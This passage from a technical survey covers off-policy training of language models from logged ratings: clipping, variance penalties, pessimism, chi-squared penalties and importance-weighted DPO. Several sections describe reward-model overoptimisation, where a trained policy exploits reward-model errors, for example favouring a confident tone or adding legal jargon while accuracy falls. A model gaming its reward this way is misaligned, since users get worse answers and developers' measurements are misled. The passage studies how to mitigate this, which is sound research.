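Swaminathan and Joachims suggest setting the limit to the highest propensity divided by the lowest. Here that is 16, which would produce a policy worth only 0.38. In their experiments they divided the 90th percentile of the propensities by the 10th, which gives 5.3 here and a policy worth 0.59. The percentile rule works better because it ignores the most extreme propensities. Neither rule suits long text, where the propensities of two ordinary responses can differ by dozens of orders of magnitude. The developer would instead have to use ratings kept out of training to compare several limits. A very low limit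 is also a mistake, because it clips every weight and gives all policies the same estimate.

Strehl and colleagues instead replace any propensity below a floor $\tau$ with $\tau$, so the weight becomes $\pi(y\mid x)/\max\{\pi_0(y\mid x),\tau\}$. Clipping leaves C's weight unchanged until it reaches the limit, so giving C a small probability always raises the estimate. A floor lowers C's weight at every probability the policy gives it. With a floor of 0.15, the estimate for always giving C falls from 1.00 to 0.33, and the trained policy chooses B.

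A developer could reasonably have chosen that floor. London and Sandler (2018), in *Bayesian Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, mention the 10th percentile of the logged propensities as one possible choice, which is 0.15 here. But if the developer collected many logs of 20 ratings, the same floor would lead to B in only about half of them and to A in nearly all the rest. A floor of 0.20 would lead to A even in this log.

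If ratings run from 0 to 1 and the propensities are correct, the average estimate with a floor never exceeds the true value. But it can be far too low, because an excellent response with a propensity well below the floor gets an estimated value near zero. Strehl and colleagues therefore guarantee only that training can produce a policy about as good as the best one whose responses all have propensities above the floor.

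A higher floor also reduces the bias caused by wrong propensities. If the recorded propensities are typically off by 0.01, the estimate for a policy with that much coverage can be biased by up to 0.20 with a floor of 0.05, but only by up to 0.05 with a floor of 0.20.

Smoothing shrinks large weights gradually, for example by raising every weight to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of 0.5, the weight of 17,300 from the 200-token example becomes about 132, and a weight of 4 becomes 2. Responses with larger weights still count more, and none loses its gradient entirely, as a response above a clipping limit does. Lower powers make training more stable but closer to unweighted fine-tuning. On the A/B/C log, smoothing with a power of 0.5 still raises C's share from 5% to 12%, because every approval of a rare response keeps some of its extra weight.

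### Subtracting the standard error

Clipping deals with one record at a time and doesn't measure how uncertain the whole estimate is. Swaminathan and Joachims add a penalty for this in a method they call counterfactual risk minimisation. Write $u_i=\min\{M,w_i\}\,r_i$ for the contribution of record $i$. Training then maximises

$$\hat V_M(\pi)-\lambda\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{n}}.$$

The square root is the standard error of the estimate, and $\lambda$ is the number of standard errors to subtract. With $\lambda=1$ and no clipping, the result is 0.54 for the logging policy, 0.48 for always giving A, 0.21 for B and 0.00 for C. A developer choosing among these four policies would keep the logging policy. That prevents harm but misses the improvement from always giving B, because three ratings are too few to distinguish a good response from a lucky one. If approvals matched the true rates,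 always giving B would score higher than the logging policy once the log had about 240 ratings.

During training, the penalty reduces the influence of records whose contribution is far above average. It multiplies each record's gradient by approximately

$$1-\lambda\,\frac{u_i-\bar u}{s\sqrt n},$$

where $\bar u$ is the average contribution and $s$ is the standard deviation. For a policy that always gives C, the factor for the single C record is zero when $\lambda=1$. The approval can no longer keep reinforcing itself.

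The justification for the penalty is a generalisation bound, which limits how far a policy's true value can fall below its estimate. For ratings from 0 to 1, Swaminathan and Joachims prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy under consideration satisfies

$$V(\pi)\;\ge\;\hat V_M(\pi)-\sqrt{\frac{18\,Q\,\mathrm{Var}(u)}{n}}-\frac{15\,M\,Q}{n-1},
\qquad Q=\log\frac{10N}{\delta}.$$

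$N$ is roughly the number of policies that can be distinguished using a log of this size. The proof uses the fact that clipping makes the estimate too low on average, so only chance can make it too high. A standard inequality bounds the chance error using the variance of the contributions. Increasing $Q$ with $N$ widens the margin enough to cover all the policies at once, including whichever one training selects.

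The bound is too loose to use directly. Even with only one policy to consider and 95% confidence, $Q$ is 5.3. With 20 ratings and a limit of 5, the last term is then about 21, although the value being estimated can't exceed 1. With 100,000 ratings that term falls to 0.004, but this still assumes one policy, and $N$ would be huge for a language model because it can represent so many.

Developers therefore tune $\lambda$ on separate ratings. If $\lambda$ is so large that every policy resembling the old system scores below zero, training will push the policy to avoid every logged response, because a policy that does so has an estimate of 0 and a standard error of 0. On the A/B/C log, the logging policy's score is positive only if $\lambda$ is below 5.9, but the bound implies a value of nearly 10. The ratings must also start at 0. Developers can rescale one-to-five-star ratings by subtracting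 1 and dividing by 4, which treats any response missing from the log as if it had earned one star.

Swaminathan and Joachims implemented the method in an algorithm called POEM and tested it on the four labelling datasets from the last section, again with simulated feedback and known propensities. The table shows the number of wrong labels per item, averaged over ten runs.

| Training | Scene | Yeast | TMC | LYRL |
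|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (logging policy) | 1.54 | 5.55 | 3.45 | 1.46 |
| Clipped IPS | 1.19 | 4.64 | 2.81 | 0.92 |
| POEM | 1.17 | 4.48 | 2.20 | 0.92 |
| Supervised training on correct labels | 0.66 | 2.82 | 1.19 | 0.22 |

Clipped IPS is POEM without the variance penalty, so the difference between those two rows is the benefit of the penalty. That benefit was statistically significant on every dataset but large only on TMC. Most of the improvement over the logging policy came from clipped IPS alone.

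The penalty also makes training slower, because the variance depends on the whole log. On TMC, POEM took 950 seconds per run, compared with 136 for clipped IPS. A version that recalculates the average and variance once per pass through the log took 276 seconds, but its error on TMC was 2.52.

*Distributionally Robust Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (Faury, Tanielian and colleagues, 2019) gives another interpretation of the penalty. An adversary changes how much each record counts, within a limited total distance, to make the estimate as low as possible. If the distance is measured by chi-squared divergence and the limit is small enough, the lowest estimate the adversary can reach equals the original estimate minus a multiple of its standard error. For the policy of always giving C, deleting the C record lowers the estimate by exactly one standard error.

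Measuring the distance by KL divergence gives a different rule, in which each record's weight is proportional to $e^{-u_i/\gamma}$, so records that raise the estimate more get less weight. With $\gamma=20$, the four policies in the example score 0.64, 0.61, 0.49 and 0.38, in the same order as before. In Faury and colleagues' tests on four datasets, this rule did better than the existing methods, including POEM. However, their guarantee covers each policy separately, and extending it to the policy that training selects requires stronger assumptions.

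London and Sandler derive a simpler penalty from a Bayesian bound. They treat a policy as a probability distribution over parameter settings and start with a distribution centred on the logging policy's parameters $\theta_0$. The bound gets looser as training moves the policy away from that starting distribution. If both distributions are normal with the same spread, the distance between them is proportional to $\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2$, so the developer penalises that quantity.

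Ordinary weight decay instead pulls the parameters towards zero, which in their models means choosing responses at random. In their experiments, pulling towards the logging policy did better than weight decay whenever the logging policy was better than random. It also did about as well as the variance penalty and was easier to compute. Their theory covers policies that score each action with a linear formula. In a large language model, two parameter changes of the same size can affect the answers very differently, so distance between parameters is a less reliable measure of risk.

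### Pessimism without full overlap

The variance penalty is a form of pessimism, since it maximises an approximate lower bound on the value. Jin, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Policy learning "without" overlap*, explain why pessimism can succeed even when the log barely covers some responses. Suppose each policy has an error margin $R(\pi)$, and that every policy's estimate is within its margin of the true value. Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy that maximises $\hat V(\pi)-R(\pi)$. Then for any other policy $\pi$,

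$$V(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;\hat V(\hat\pi)-R(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;\hat V(\pi)-R(\pi)\;\ge\;V(\pi)-2R(\pi).$$

The outer steps follow from the margins, and the middle step holds because training chose $\hat\pi$ over $\pi$. The final expression contains only the margin of $\pi$, so if $\pi$ is the best policy, the trained policy falls short of it by at most twice that margin, however wide the margins of bad policies are. Ordinary maximisation has no such bound, because it will choose a bad policy, such as always giving C, if that policy's value is overestimated enough.

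The log needs to cover good answers well but not terrible ones, which is encouraging for a developer whose old assistant seldom wrote terrible answers. If the best policy has a wide margin, the guarantee is only that training will do nearly as well as the good policies that the log covers.

Jin and colleagues calculate the margin from the propensities alone, for policies that always give the same response to a given prompt. They take the largest of three quantities and multiply it by a constant. The quantity that usually matters is

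$$\frac1n\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{\pi_0(\pi(x_i)\mid x_i)}},$$

where $\pi(x_i)$ is the policy's response to prompt $x_i$. On the A/B/C log, it is 0.25 for A, 0.58 for B and 1.00 for C. Because the margin ignores the ratings, a few identical ratings can't make a rarely shown response look certain. With the constant set to 1, the scores are 0.375 for A, 0.09 for B and 0 for C, so training would choose A.

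The proof requires a much larger constant. With a million ratings of these three responses, the proof would guarantee only that the trained policy's value is within 0.34 of B's. In practice, Jin and colleagues choose the constant by cross-validation, and they report that pessimism helped in simulations and on 33 real datasets. They also prove that no method can avoid depending on how well the log covers the best policy.

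They argue that clipping weakens this guarantee, because its bias can hide a good policy whose actions rarely appear in the log. Their own method has a different limitation for text. A policy that always writes the same 200-token answer to a prompt may be choosing a response with a propensity of $10^{-60}$, which would make its margin too wide to be useful. The policy would have to stay random and close to the logging policy to have a usable margin.

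### KL and chi-squared penalties

RLHF already keeps the policy close to a reference policy with a KL penalty, and Bhargava and colleagues subtract the same penalty from their off-policy estimates. With strength $\beta$, the policy that maximises the penalised IPS estimate for a single prompt gives each response with probability proportional to

$$\pi_0(y)\,e^{\hat r(y)/\beta},$$

where $\hat r(y)$ is the estimate for always giving $y$. On the A/B/C log these estimates are 0.625, 0.667 and 1.00. A strength of 0.5 doubles C's share to 10% and leaves B's share almost unchanged. At a strength of 0.1, the policy gives C two-thirds of the time.

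The penalty limits how far the policy moves but does little to account for where the estimate is weak. The KL divergence from the logging policy is 1.9 for always giving B and 3.0 for always giving C. Removing one rating would reduce the estimate for C from 1.00 to 0, but the KL penalty for C is only about 1.6 times the penalty for B.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that this makes the KL penalty too weak to prevent overoptimisation. They propose a chi-squared penalty, which subtracts $\beta$ times

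$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right]
=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\!\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right)^{\!2}\right].$$

The right-hand side is the average squared importance weight in the log. In a large log, dividing the number of records by this average gives the effective sample size, so the penalty discourages a policy from relying on too few records. The average is 1 for the logging policy, 1.25 for always giving A, 6.7 for always giving B and 20 for always giving C.

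The penalties differ more for long text. In the earlier example of 200 choices between two words, where the target policy favours one word 60% to 40%, the KL divergence from the logging policy is only about 4, but the average squared weight is about 2,550.

Huang and colleagues also compare the largest weight that each penalty permits. If rewards range from 0 to $R$, the optimal policy's weights can reach about $e^{R/\beta}$ with a KL penalty, but only about $1+R/\beta$ with the chi-squared penalty. For $R=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, these limits are roughly 22,000 and 11. On the A/B/C log at the same strength, C's weight is 13.5 with the KL penalty and 2.75 with the chi-squared penalty. The chi-squared penalty makes the policy safer, but it still can't be used to identify C as the worst response.

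When training with a reward model, the developer subtracts $\beta$ times the importance weight from each response's reward, instead of $\beta$ times its logarithm as in ordinary RLHF. If the target policy is 5% more likely than the logging policy to choose each token of a 200-token response, the deduction is $17{,}300\beta$ instead of $9.8\beta$. For training on comparisons, Huang and colleagues' method, χPO, changes DPO only by replacing $\log z$ with $z+\log z$, where $z$ is the ratio of the trained policy's probability to the reference policy's. The added $z$ adds the chi-squared penalty, and the logarithm keeps every probability above zero, which the derivation requires.

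Huang and colleagues prove that χPO's shortfall against any comparison policy shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{C/n}$, where $C$ is the comparison policy's average squared weight and $n$ is the number of comparisons. As in Jin and colleagues' work, the guarantee depends on how well the log covers the comparison policy, whereas guarantees for DPO depend on the worst-covered policy that training could have selected. Huang and colleagues also show that adding a fine-tuning term to DPO, which other researchers had proposed for the same purpose, doesn't generally solve this problem.

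The drawback is that improvements far from the logging policy require much more data. Matching a policy with an average squared weight of 2,550 to the same accuracy would take 2,550 times as many comparisons as matching the logging policy. The ideal strength depends on the true values and coverage of the policies, which the developer doesn't know, and Huang and colleagues have no way to find it from the data. The developer can instead set the strength in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, so quadrupling the log halves the strength.

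The proof also relies on the Bradley–Terry model. Huang and colleagues show that when preferences can be cyclic, no method can offer a guarantee based only on how well the log covers the best policy.

### Guarantees of doing no worse than the old system

A company may care more about not releasing a worse policy than about finding the best one. Jin and colleagues' inequality helps somewhat, because $\pi$ can be the logging policy, whose margin is usually narrow, but the new policy could still be worse by twice that margin. To be confident of no loss, the company would have to keep the logging policy unless the new policy's lower bound exceeded the logging policy's upper bound. On the A/B/C log, with margins of one standard error, the new policy's lower bound would have to exceed 0.76, but no mixture has a lower bound above 0.55.

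Search companies have the same problem when they learn from clicks. Gupta (2025), in *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models*, calls a new ranking policy safe if it performs at least as well as the one in production. His first method maximises a lower bound on the quality of the ranking. The method compares how much the two policies expose each document to users, rather than the probabilities of entire rankings. Gupta finds the method most valuable when clicks are scarce, because ordinary off-policy training is then most likely to produce a bad policy.

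The guarantee depends on a model of how users click, for example how much less often they examine lower results. If real users behave differently, the guarantee no longer holds. Gupta's second method, proximal ranking policy optimisation, has a guarantee that holds however users behave, even adversarially. It removes the incentive for the new policy to rank documents very differently from a policy already known to be safe.

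Simple arithmetic shows how a limit on change can protect users without any knowledge of their preferences. Suppose ratings run from 0 to 1, and the developer ensures that no response becomes less than 0.8 times as likely as before. Whatever users like, the policy keeps at least 80% of its old value:

$$V(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}[\,w\,r(x,y)\,]\;\ge\;0.8\,V(\pi_0).$$

For the A/B/C logging policy, this guarantees a value of at least 0.48. This guarantee holds even if the logged propensities are wrong or the ratings are meaningless, as long as the limit applies to the actual policies.

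Keeping the policy within what the log supports severely restricts what it can learn. To keep every 200-token response at least 0.8 times as likely as before, the developer would have to stop any token's probability from falling by more than about 0.1%. The model could then hardly learn to stop writing an answer that users dislike.

### Choosing among fewer actions

The difficulties with long responses arise because the policy chooses among an enormous number of texts. A developer can avoid these difficulties by training the policy to choose among fewer options, such as a small set of instructions to give the model.

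Kiyohara and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data*, take this approach. The policy chooses a prompt from a fixed set, and a frozen language model generates the text. If $G(y\mid x,p)$ is the model's probability of writing text $y$ when it receives prompt $p$, the importance weight of a logged prompt and its text is

$$\frac{\pi(p\mid x)\,G(y\mid x,p)}{\pi_0(p\mid x)\,G(y\mid x,p)}=\frac{\pi(p\mid x)}{\pi_0(p\mid x)}.$$

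The probability of the text cancels, so if the old system picked one of five prompts at random, no weight can exceed 5, however long the text. The weights grow again with a larger set of prompts, so Kiyohara and colleagues also use the similarity between generated sentences. Feedback on one sentence then provides information about other prompts that tend to produce similar sentences. The log must record which prompt the system used, and the frozen model can only write what at least one of the prompts elicits.

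*POTEC* (2024) handles large sets of actions by grouping them into clusters. One part of the policy, trained with an off-policy gradient, chooses a cluster. The other chooses an action within that cluster, using a model that predicts each action's reward. The developer therefore needs importance weights only for the choice of cluster, which has fewer options and more data for each.

The choice of clusters matters. Suppose B and C form one cluster and A another. The logging policy gives a response from the B–C cluster 20% of the time, and users approved of three of the four responses shown, so the cluster looks better than A. If the reward model uses the approval rates in the log, it then chooses C over B, because C's only rating was an approval. With more ratings, it would choose B.

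POTEC also needs a complete list of actions, which a developer doesn't have for open-ended text. In *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data*, Schweisthal and colleagues point out that if a separate generator writes new text within a chosen cluster, the developer can't tell from the log how good that text is. The resulting policy could even be worse than the old one. Their alternative, PolicyLift, uses the old system to write the responses.

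PolicyLift first trains a network to assign each logged response to one of a few types. The training has three aims:

- The type should help predict the rating a response receives.
- Each type should appear across the whole range of prompts. If nearly all the bulleted answers in a log were about programming, the log would contain little evidence about bulleted answers to medical questions.
- No type should be very rare overall.

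PolicyLift then predicts the average rating for each response type on each prompt. It chooses the type with the highest predicted rating among those the old system would produce with probability at least $\tau$. This step works like the direct method and doesn't use importance weights. To answer a user, PolicyLift samples responses from the old system until one has the chosen type.

If the old system produces that type with probability 0.05, finding a match takes 20 attempts on average. PolicyLift limits the number of attempts and falls back on an ordinary response if none match. With a limit of 50, that would happen about 8% of the time. A threshold of $\tau=0.05$ also prevents the policy from making any response more than 20 times as likely as it was under the old system, whereas clipping limits only the weights in the estimate.

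Schweisthal and colleagues prove that, without a cap on attempts, the deployed system's value equals the value of the policy over types, so if choosing different types would truly improve the average rating, users get the whole improvement. But the policy can still choose the wrong type. On the A/B/C log, with B and C as one type, the estimated approval rate is 0.75. Resampling would produce B 75% of the time and C 25%, the same mixture as clipping at 5, which has a true approval rate of only 0.60.

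Schweisthal and colleagues tested PolicyLift on OfflinePrompts, a public benchmark of personalised text about films. Mistral, a language model, generated the texts, and a simulator trained on real users' responses supplied the feedback. The values below are averages over five runs, with standard errors.

| Policy | Value |
|---|---|
| Old system | 0.103 |
| Prompt selection with a reward model | 0.227 ± 0.011 |
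| PolicyLift | 0.236 ± 0.003 |
| Prompt selection in the style of Kiyohara and colleagues | 0.268 ± 0.046 |

Unlike both prompt-selection methods, PolicyLift had no information about which prompts had produced the logged texts, but it still more than doubled the old system's value. Kiyohara and colleagues' approach had the highest average, but its results varied too much between runs to show which method is better.

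The evidence that PolicyLift needs its learned types is mixed. On OfflinePrompts, it gained 0.133 over the old system, compared with 0.012 with random types. In another test, GPT-5.4 mini wrote headlines for real articles and a formula supplied the ratings. PolicyLift gained 0.048 with learned types and 0.040 with random types, a difference within the margin of error. Without the requirements that types be common and appear across many prompts, the gain on headlines fell to 0.006, while the gain on OfflinePrompts rose slightly to 0.150 but varied much more between runs.

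PolicyLift can't improve the quality of responses within a type, because they still come from the old system. Suppose the types are brief and long answers, and half the long answers are accurate and have 100% approval, while the other half contain errors and have 60%. Choosing long answers every time would give a value of 0.80, and half of those answers would still contain errors. A developer could separate accurate answers from inaccurate ones by using more types, but each type would have fewer ratings and take more attempts to sample.

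## Choosing between an estimator and a reward model

All the restraints in the last section keep the policy close to the old system. To improve much on that system, the developer has to rely on predictions about responses that nobody rated, which usually means using a reward model. The length of the responses and the number of ratings mainly determine whether the reward model's errors do less harm than a weighted estimator's noise.

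### How response length affects the choice

In an earlier example, the logging policy chose between two words with equal probability at each token, and the target policy chose one of them 60% of the time. Suppose users approve of 60% of responses, regardless of importance weight, and a reward model misjudges the target policy's value by 10 percentage points. The table shows how many ratings IPS would need to reduce its typical error to the same size.

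| Response length | Average squared weight | Ratings needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 2.2 | 100 |
| 100 tokens | 50 | 3,000 |
| 200 tokens | 2,550 | 150,000 |
| 400 tokens | 6.5 million | 390 million |

For 20-token responses, a modest log of ratings gives a better estimate than this reward model, but hardly any company has enough ratings to do the same for 400-token responses. The difference between the policies matters just as much as response length. If the target favoured one word by only 55% to 45%, 200-token responses would need about 400 ratings instead of 150,000. A weighted estimator can therefore work for long text, but only while the two policies are almost identical.

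These figures are for evaluating one fixed policy. Training also exploits the errors of both methods. With a reward model, the policy keeps generating new responses and training reinforces those the reward model scores too highly, so training can exploit errors on responses that never appeared in the log.

Few studies compare the two methods directly, and their results don't show that either is better. In Bhargava and colleagues' synthetic tests, no estimator clearly beat DPO. In Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency's experiments, a poor reward model made the doubly robust method worse than plain fine-tuning.

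### Overoptimisation of reward models

An example adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how a reward model can look accurate on the log and still mislead training. The old system gives three responses with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%, and users approve of them 90%, 60% and 40% of the time. The reward model's score gives 60% of the weight to approval and 40% to an irrelevant feature, such as a confident tone, that only the third response has. The scores are therefore 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, and the response users approve of least scores highest. The model would still do well in a test on the old system's output, because it ranks the two common responses correctly.

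Training with a KL penalty of strength 0.1 raises the average score from 0.45 to 0.53 and approval from 74% to 82%. Reducing the strength to 0.02 leads to overoptimisation. The score rises further to 0.63, but approval falls to 47% because the policy now gives the third response 86% of the time.

Measuring this effect precisely would take a huge number of human judgements. So in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced people with a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. They used its choices between pairs of responses to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised GPT-3 policies against the proxies, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-N sampling, and scored the results with the gold model.

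The gold score rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the improvement in the gold score was approximately

$$R_{\text{best-of-N}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

$\alpha$ describes the initial gain and $\beta$ how quickly overoptimisation reduces it. Both depend on the method and the proxy. For best-of-N, the gold score peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$, where the improvement is $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$, so halving $\beta$ doubles the peak improvement. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using values of $N$ up to 1,000, and it still fit when they tested it with values up to 60,000.

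Several of their findings matter to a developer with a limited log:

- With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same comparisons didn't improve the gold score, but using four times as many did.
- Larger reward models and more data both reduced overoptimisation. A larger policy gained less from training but didn't overoptimise more.
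- The KL penalty worked like early stopping. It didn't produce a higher gold score at a given distance from the starting policy, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

The gold model always gave the same answer to the same comparison, but people don't, so a log of human feedback would probably need more than 2,000 comparisons.

Gao and colleagues also show that random noise in the reward model can't easily explain the fall in the true score. If the errors are independent of quality, and both are normally distributed with equal variance, half of any increase in the proxy score is real improvement, so the true score rises more slowly than the proxy but doesn't fall. A fall needs another cause, such as errors that are larger for the responses that training favours. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that adding the same constant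 to every score does no harm, because the ranking stays the same. It also describes conditions under which true quality rises throughout, falls immediately, or falls before it rises, so a developer can't assume the usual rise followed by a fall.

Overoptimisation still occurs with newer methods and models. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports it in RLHF, DPO and methods that select among several responses. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) cites evidence that it persists even when developers repeat RLHF in several rounds. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a small study of legal reasoning, the training reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 between steps 15 and 45, while accuracy on 84 separate questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, the answers were 86 words longer on average and contained more citations and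 legal jargon. Of 320 test questions, the model had gone from right to wrong on 141 and from wrong to right on 4.

A developer with a fixed log needs to know how far training can go before this happens. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), earlier research often took the reward model as given and didn't examine how much divergence its preference data could support.

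### Overoptimisation without a separate reward model

DPO doesn't avoid the problem, because any mistake in its implied reward, $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, is also a mistake in the policy. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two similar methods, IPO and SLiC, on summarising Reddit posts. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters at seven values of $\beta$, and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

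With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference. When $\beta$ was small, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter models did best after only a quarter of the training data. The smallest models began to overoptimise almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Correcting for response length didn't solve overoptimisation. The accuracy of the implied rewards on preference pairs had little relation to the win rate, so it was also a poor guide to when to stop training.

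Rafailov and colleagues explain the decline with an example. Suppose one person prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and the log doesn't contain a third response, C. If the reference policy gives A and B equal probability, DPO's loss is lowest whenever the trained policy also gives them equal probability. The trained policy could produce A and B half the time each, or one time in a million each and C the rest of the time. The loss is the same in both cases, even if C is terrible. Self-normalised IPS has a similar weakness, since it doesn't control where the probability taken from logged responses goes. In a small test with a single preference between two sequences, neural networks trained with each of the three methods reduced the probability of both logged sequences and moved much of it to sequences outside the data.

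### Correcting DPO with importance weights

*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2025) attributes the decline to the way DPO restrains the policy. Near the start of training, DPO's loss contains a penalty that works like a KL penalty, but only for responses the current policy would write. Once the policy has moved away from the logged responses, the penalty no longer keeps it close to the reference.

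Their correction is to weight each logged pair by how likely the current policy is to write both responses. Let $w^+$ and $w^-$ be the importance weights of the preferred and rejected responses, and $M$ a cap. Training minimises the average of

$$-\min\{M,\;w^+w^-\}\,\log\sigma\!\bigl(\beta\log w^+-\beta\log w^-\bigr),$$

where $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as in KTO. Without the first factor, this is ordinary DPO.

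The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B on Reddit summaries, using a reward model to supply the preferences and evaluate the results. With weak regularisation, most of the existing methods did best after 30% to 40% of the data and then declined. The weighted version kept improving or stayed level over two passes through the data, and stayed much closer to the reference. Performance was best with a cap of about 2.7.

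They also trained on Anthropic's helpful and harmless conversations and on UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions. GPT-4 compared responses from the models trained on the conversations with the dataset's preferred responses. The other two columns show automated benchmark scores for the models trained on UltraFeedback.

| Method | Conversations, win rate | AlpacaEval 2.0, win rate | MT-Bench, score out of 10 |
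|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.1% | 5.8% | 5.39 |
| DPO with a fine-tuning term | 66.5% | 5.8% | 5.29 |
| χPO | 67.2% | 6.9% | 5.09 |
| Importance-weighted DPO | 74.0% | 6.3% | 5.44 |

The gains over DPO are small but consistent, while χPO did better on AlpacaEval. The method seems to work mainly by stopping training at the right time. The average weight fell as training went on, so the logged pairs had less and less influence, which Nguyen and colleagues describe as automatic early stopping. But by the earlier check, an average weight far below 1 means the log no longer represents what the policy writes, so the weighted loss is a poor measure of how good the new responses are. The proof also assumes that the reference policy wrote the logged responses, but a different model wrote the Anthropic conversations.

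### Reweighting the reward model's data

Importance weights can also improve a separate reward model. A reward model that can't be accurate everywhere will fit the responses that are common in its training data, and these become less relevant as the policy changes. More comparisons from the old model don't solve this. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, instead retrain the reward model during training so that it concentrates on the responses the current policy would give. The method needs no new labels:

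1. Sample pairs of responses from the starting model, collect preferences and train a reward model on them.
2. Train the policy against this reward model for a fixed period, with a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model.
3. For each logged pair, multiply the importance weights of the two responses, with the current policy as the target policy.
4. Train the reward model again on the same pairs and preferences, multiplying each pair's loss by this product.
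5. Continue training the policy with the new reward model, and measure the KL penalty from the current policy instead of the starting model.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5.

With enough data, overlap and bounded weights, the result is the best available reward model for the current policy's responses. However, its error bound grows in proportion to the largest weight, so long responses cause the same difficulty as for IPS.

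The main tests used about 278,000 pairs of responses. An 8-billion-parameter reward model labelled the preferred response in each pair and evaluated the final policies. The table shows win rates against the datasets' reference responses. The ordinary RLHF column shows results for PPO, except for the largest model, which uses GRPO, a similar algorithm.

| Model and task | DPO | Ordinary RLHF | Corrected, three rounds |
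|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 43.7% | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 76.1% | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 64.8% | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 70.3% | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Pythia 1B, short chat | 12.4% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, short chat | 67.6% | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The corrected method was best in every row. It also won 70.4% of comparisons, against 57.0% for PPO, when GPT-4.1 nano supplied the preferences and judged the results. For Pythia 1B, training took 653 minutes instead of 549.

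But the importance weights may explain little of the improvement. To reduce variance, Ackermann and colleagues raised every weight to the power 0.001. This turns a weight of a million into 1.014 and a weight of one in a million into 0.986, so the pairs counted almost equally. In a separate test with one run of each method, PPO won 59.6% of comparisons. Changing only the starting point of the KL penalty raised this to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. Most of the gain therefore came from letting the policy move further in stages. The remaining four points could be partly chance, since results varied by two or three points between runs. The researchers did not test retraining the reward model with equal weights, which would have shown whether retraining alone was enough.

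### Testing the highest-rated responses

Reweighting old ratings can't show what people think of a response unlike any in the log. A developer who can get a few new ratings could collect them for the responses that the reward model scores highest, since training will reinforce these. In the A/B/C log, if 20 more users were shown C, about 6 would approve. C's approval rate in the log would fall from 100% to about 33%, and training would no longer prefer it.

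Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on a different kind of feedback in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*. Their policy, Qwen3.8-27B, proposes changes to how small language models are trained. The feedback on a proposal is the measured improvement in the small model after training it with the change. One such run can take 45 GPU-hours, and they estimate that testing every proposal the policy makes during its training could cost over $16 million.

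Most proposals therefore get a prediction instead. GPT-6 Sol acts as the reward model, predicting the improvement from records of past experiments. The method, LM2LM, starts with 100 real experiments. It pauses policy training after steps 16, 40 and 64 to run some of the current policy's highest-rated proposals, then adds the outcomes to the records. It runs another 100 experiments in total across the three pauses.

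When the records stayed fixed, the reward model's accuracy at ranking pairs of proposals fell from 72% at step 16 to 37% by step 128, below the 50% expected from guessing. With a fourth round of real tests, the updated version was still right 61% of the time. In one case, GPT-6 Sol wrongly predicted that a change would help NanoChat, one of the model families. With fixed records, NanoChat's share of the training proposals grew from 30% to 79%. After the first real tests corrected the prediction, NanoChat's share fell to 8%.

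The choice of proposals to test also mattered. The table compares three ways of using 200 experiments, with improvement given in thousandths of a bit per byte, a measure of how well the model predicts text.

| The additional 100 experiments | Average improvement |
|---|---|
| Random, before training | 14.8 |
| Random proposals from the current policy | 10.8 |
| Highest-rated proposals from the current policy | 17.1 |

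This is good evidence that a strong language model used as a reward model can still be exploited, and that a small number of real outcomes can help. The average includes some failures, though, such as NanoChat, where the trained policy's proposals made the models slightly worse. Validation losses are also much less noisy than thumbs-up ratings, so a chat developer would probably need several ratings for each response. Paid raters could supply them without exposing users to bad answers. If the developer also uses the new ratings in an importance-weighted estimate, the propensities must include the chance that the reward model selected the response for rating.

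### Which approach needs less data

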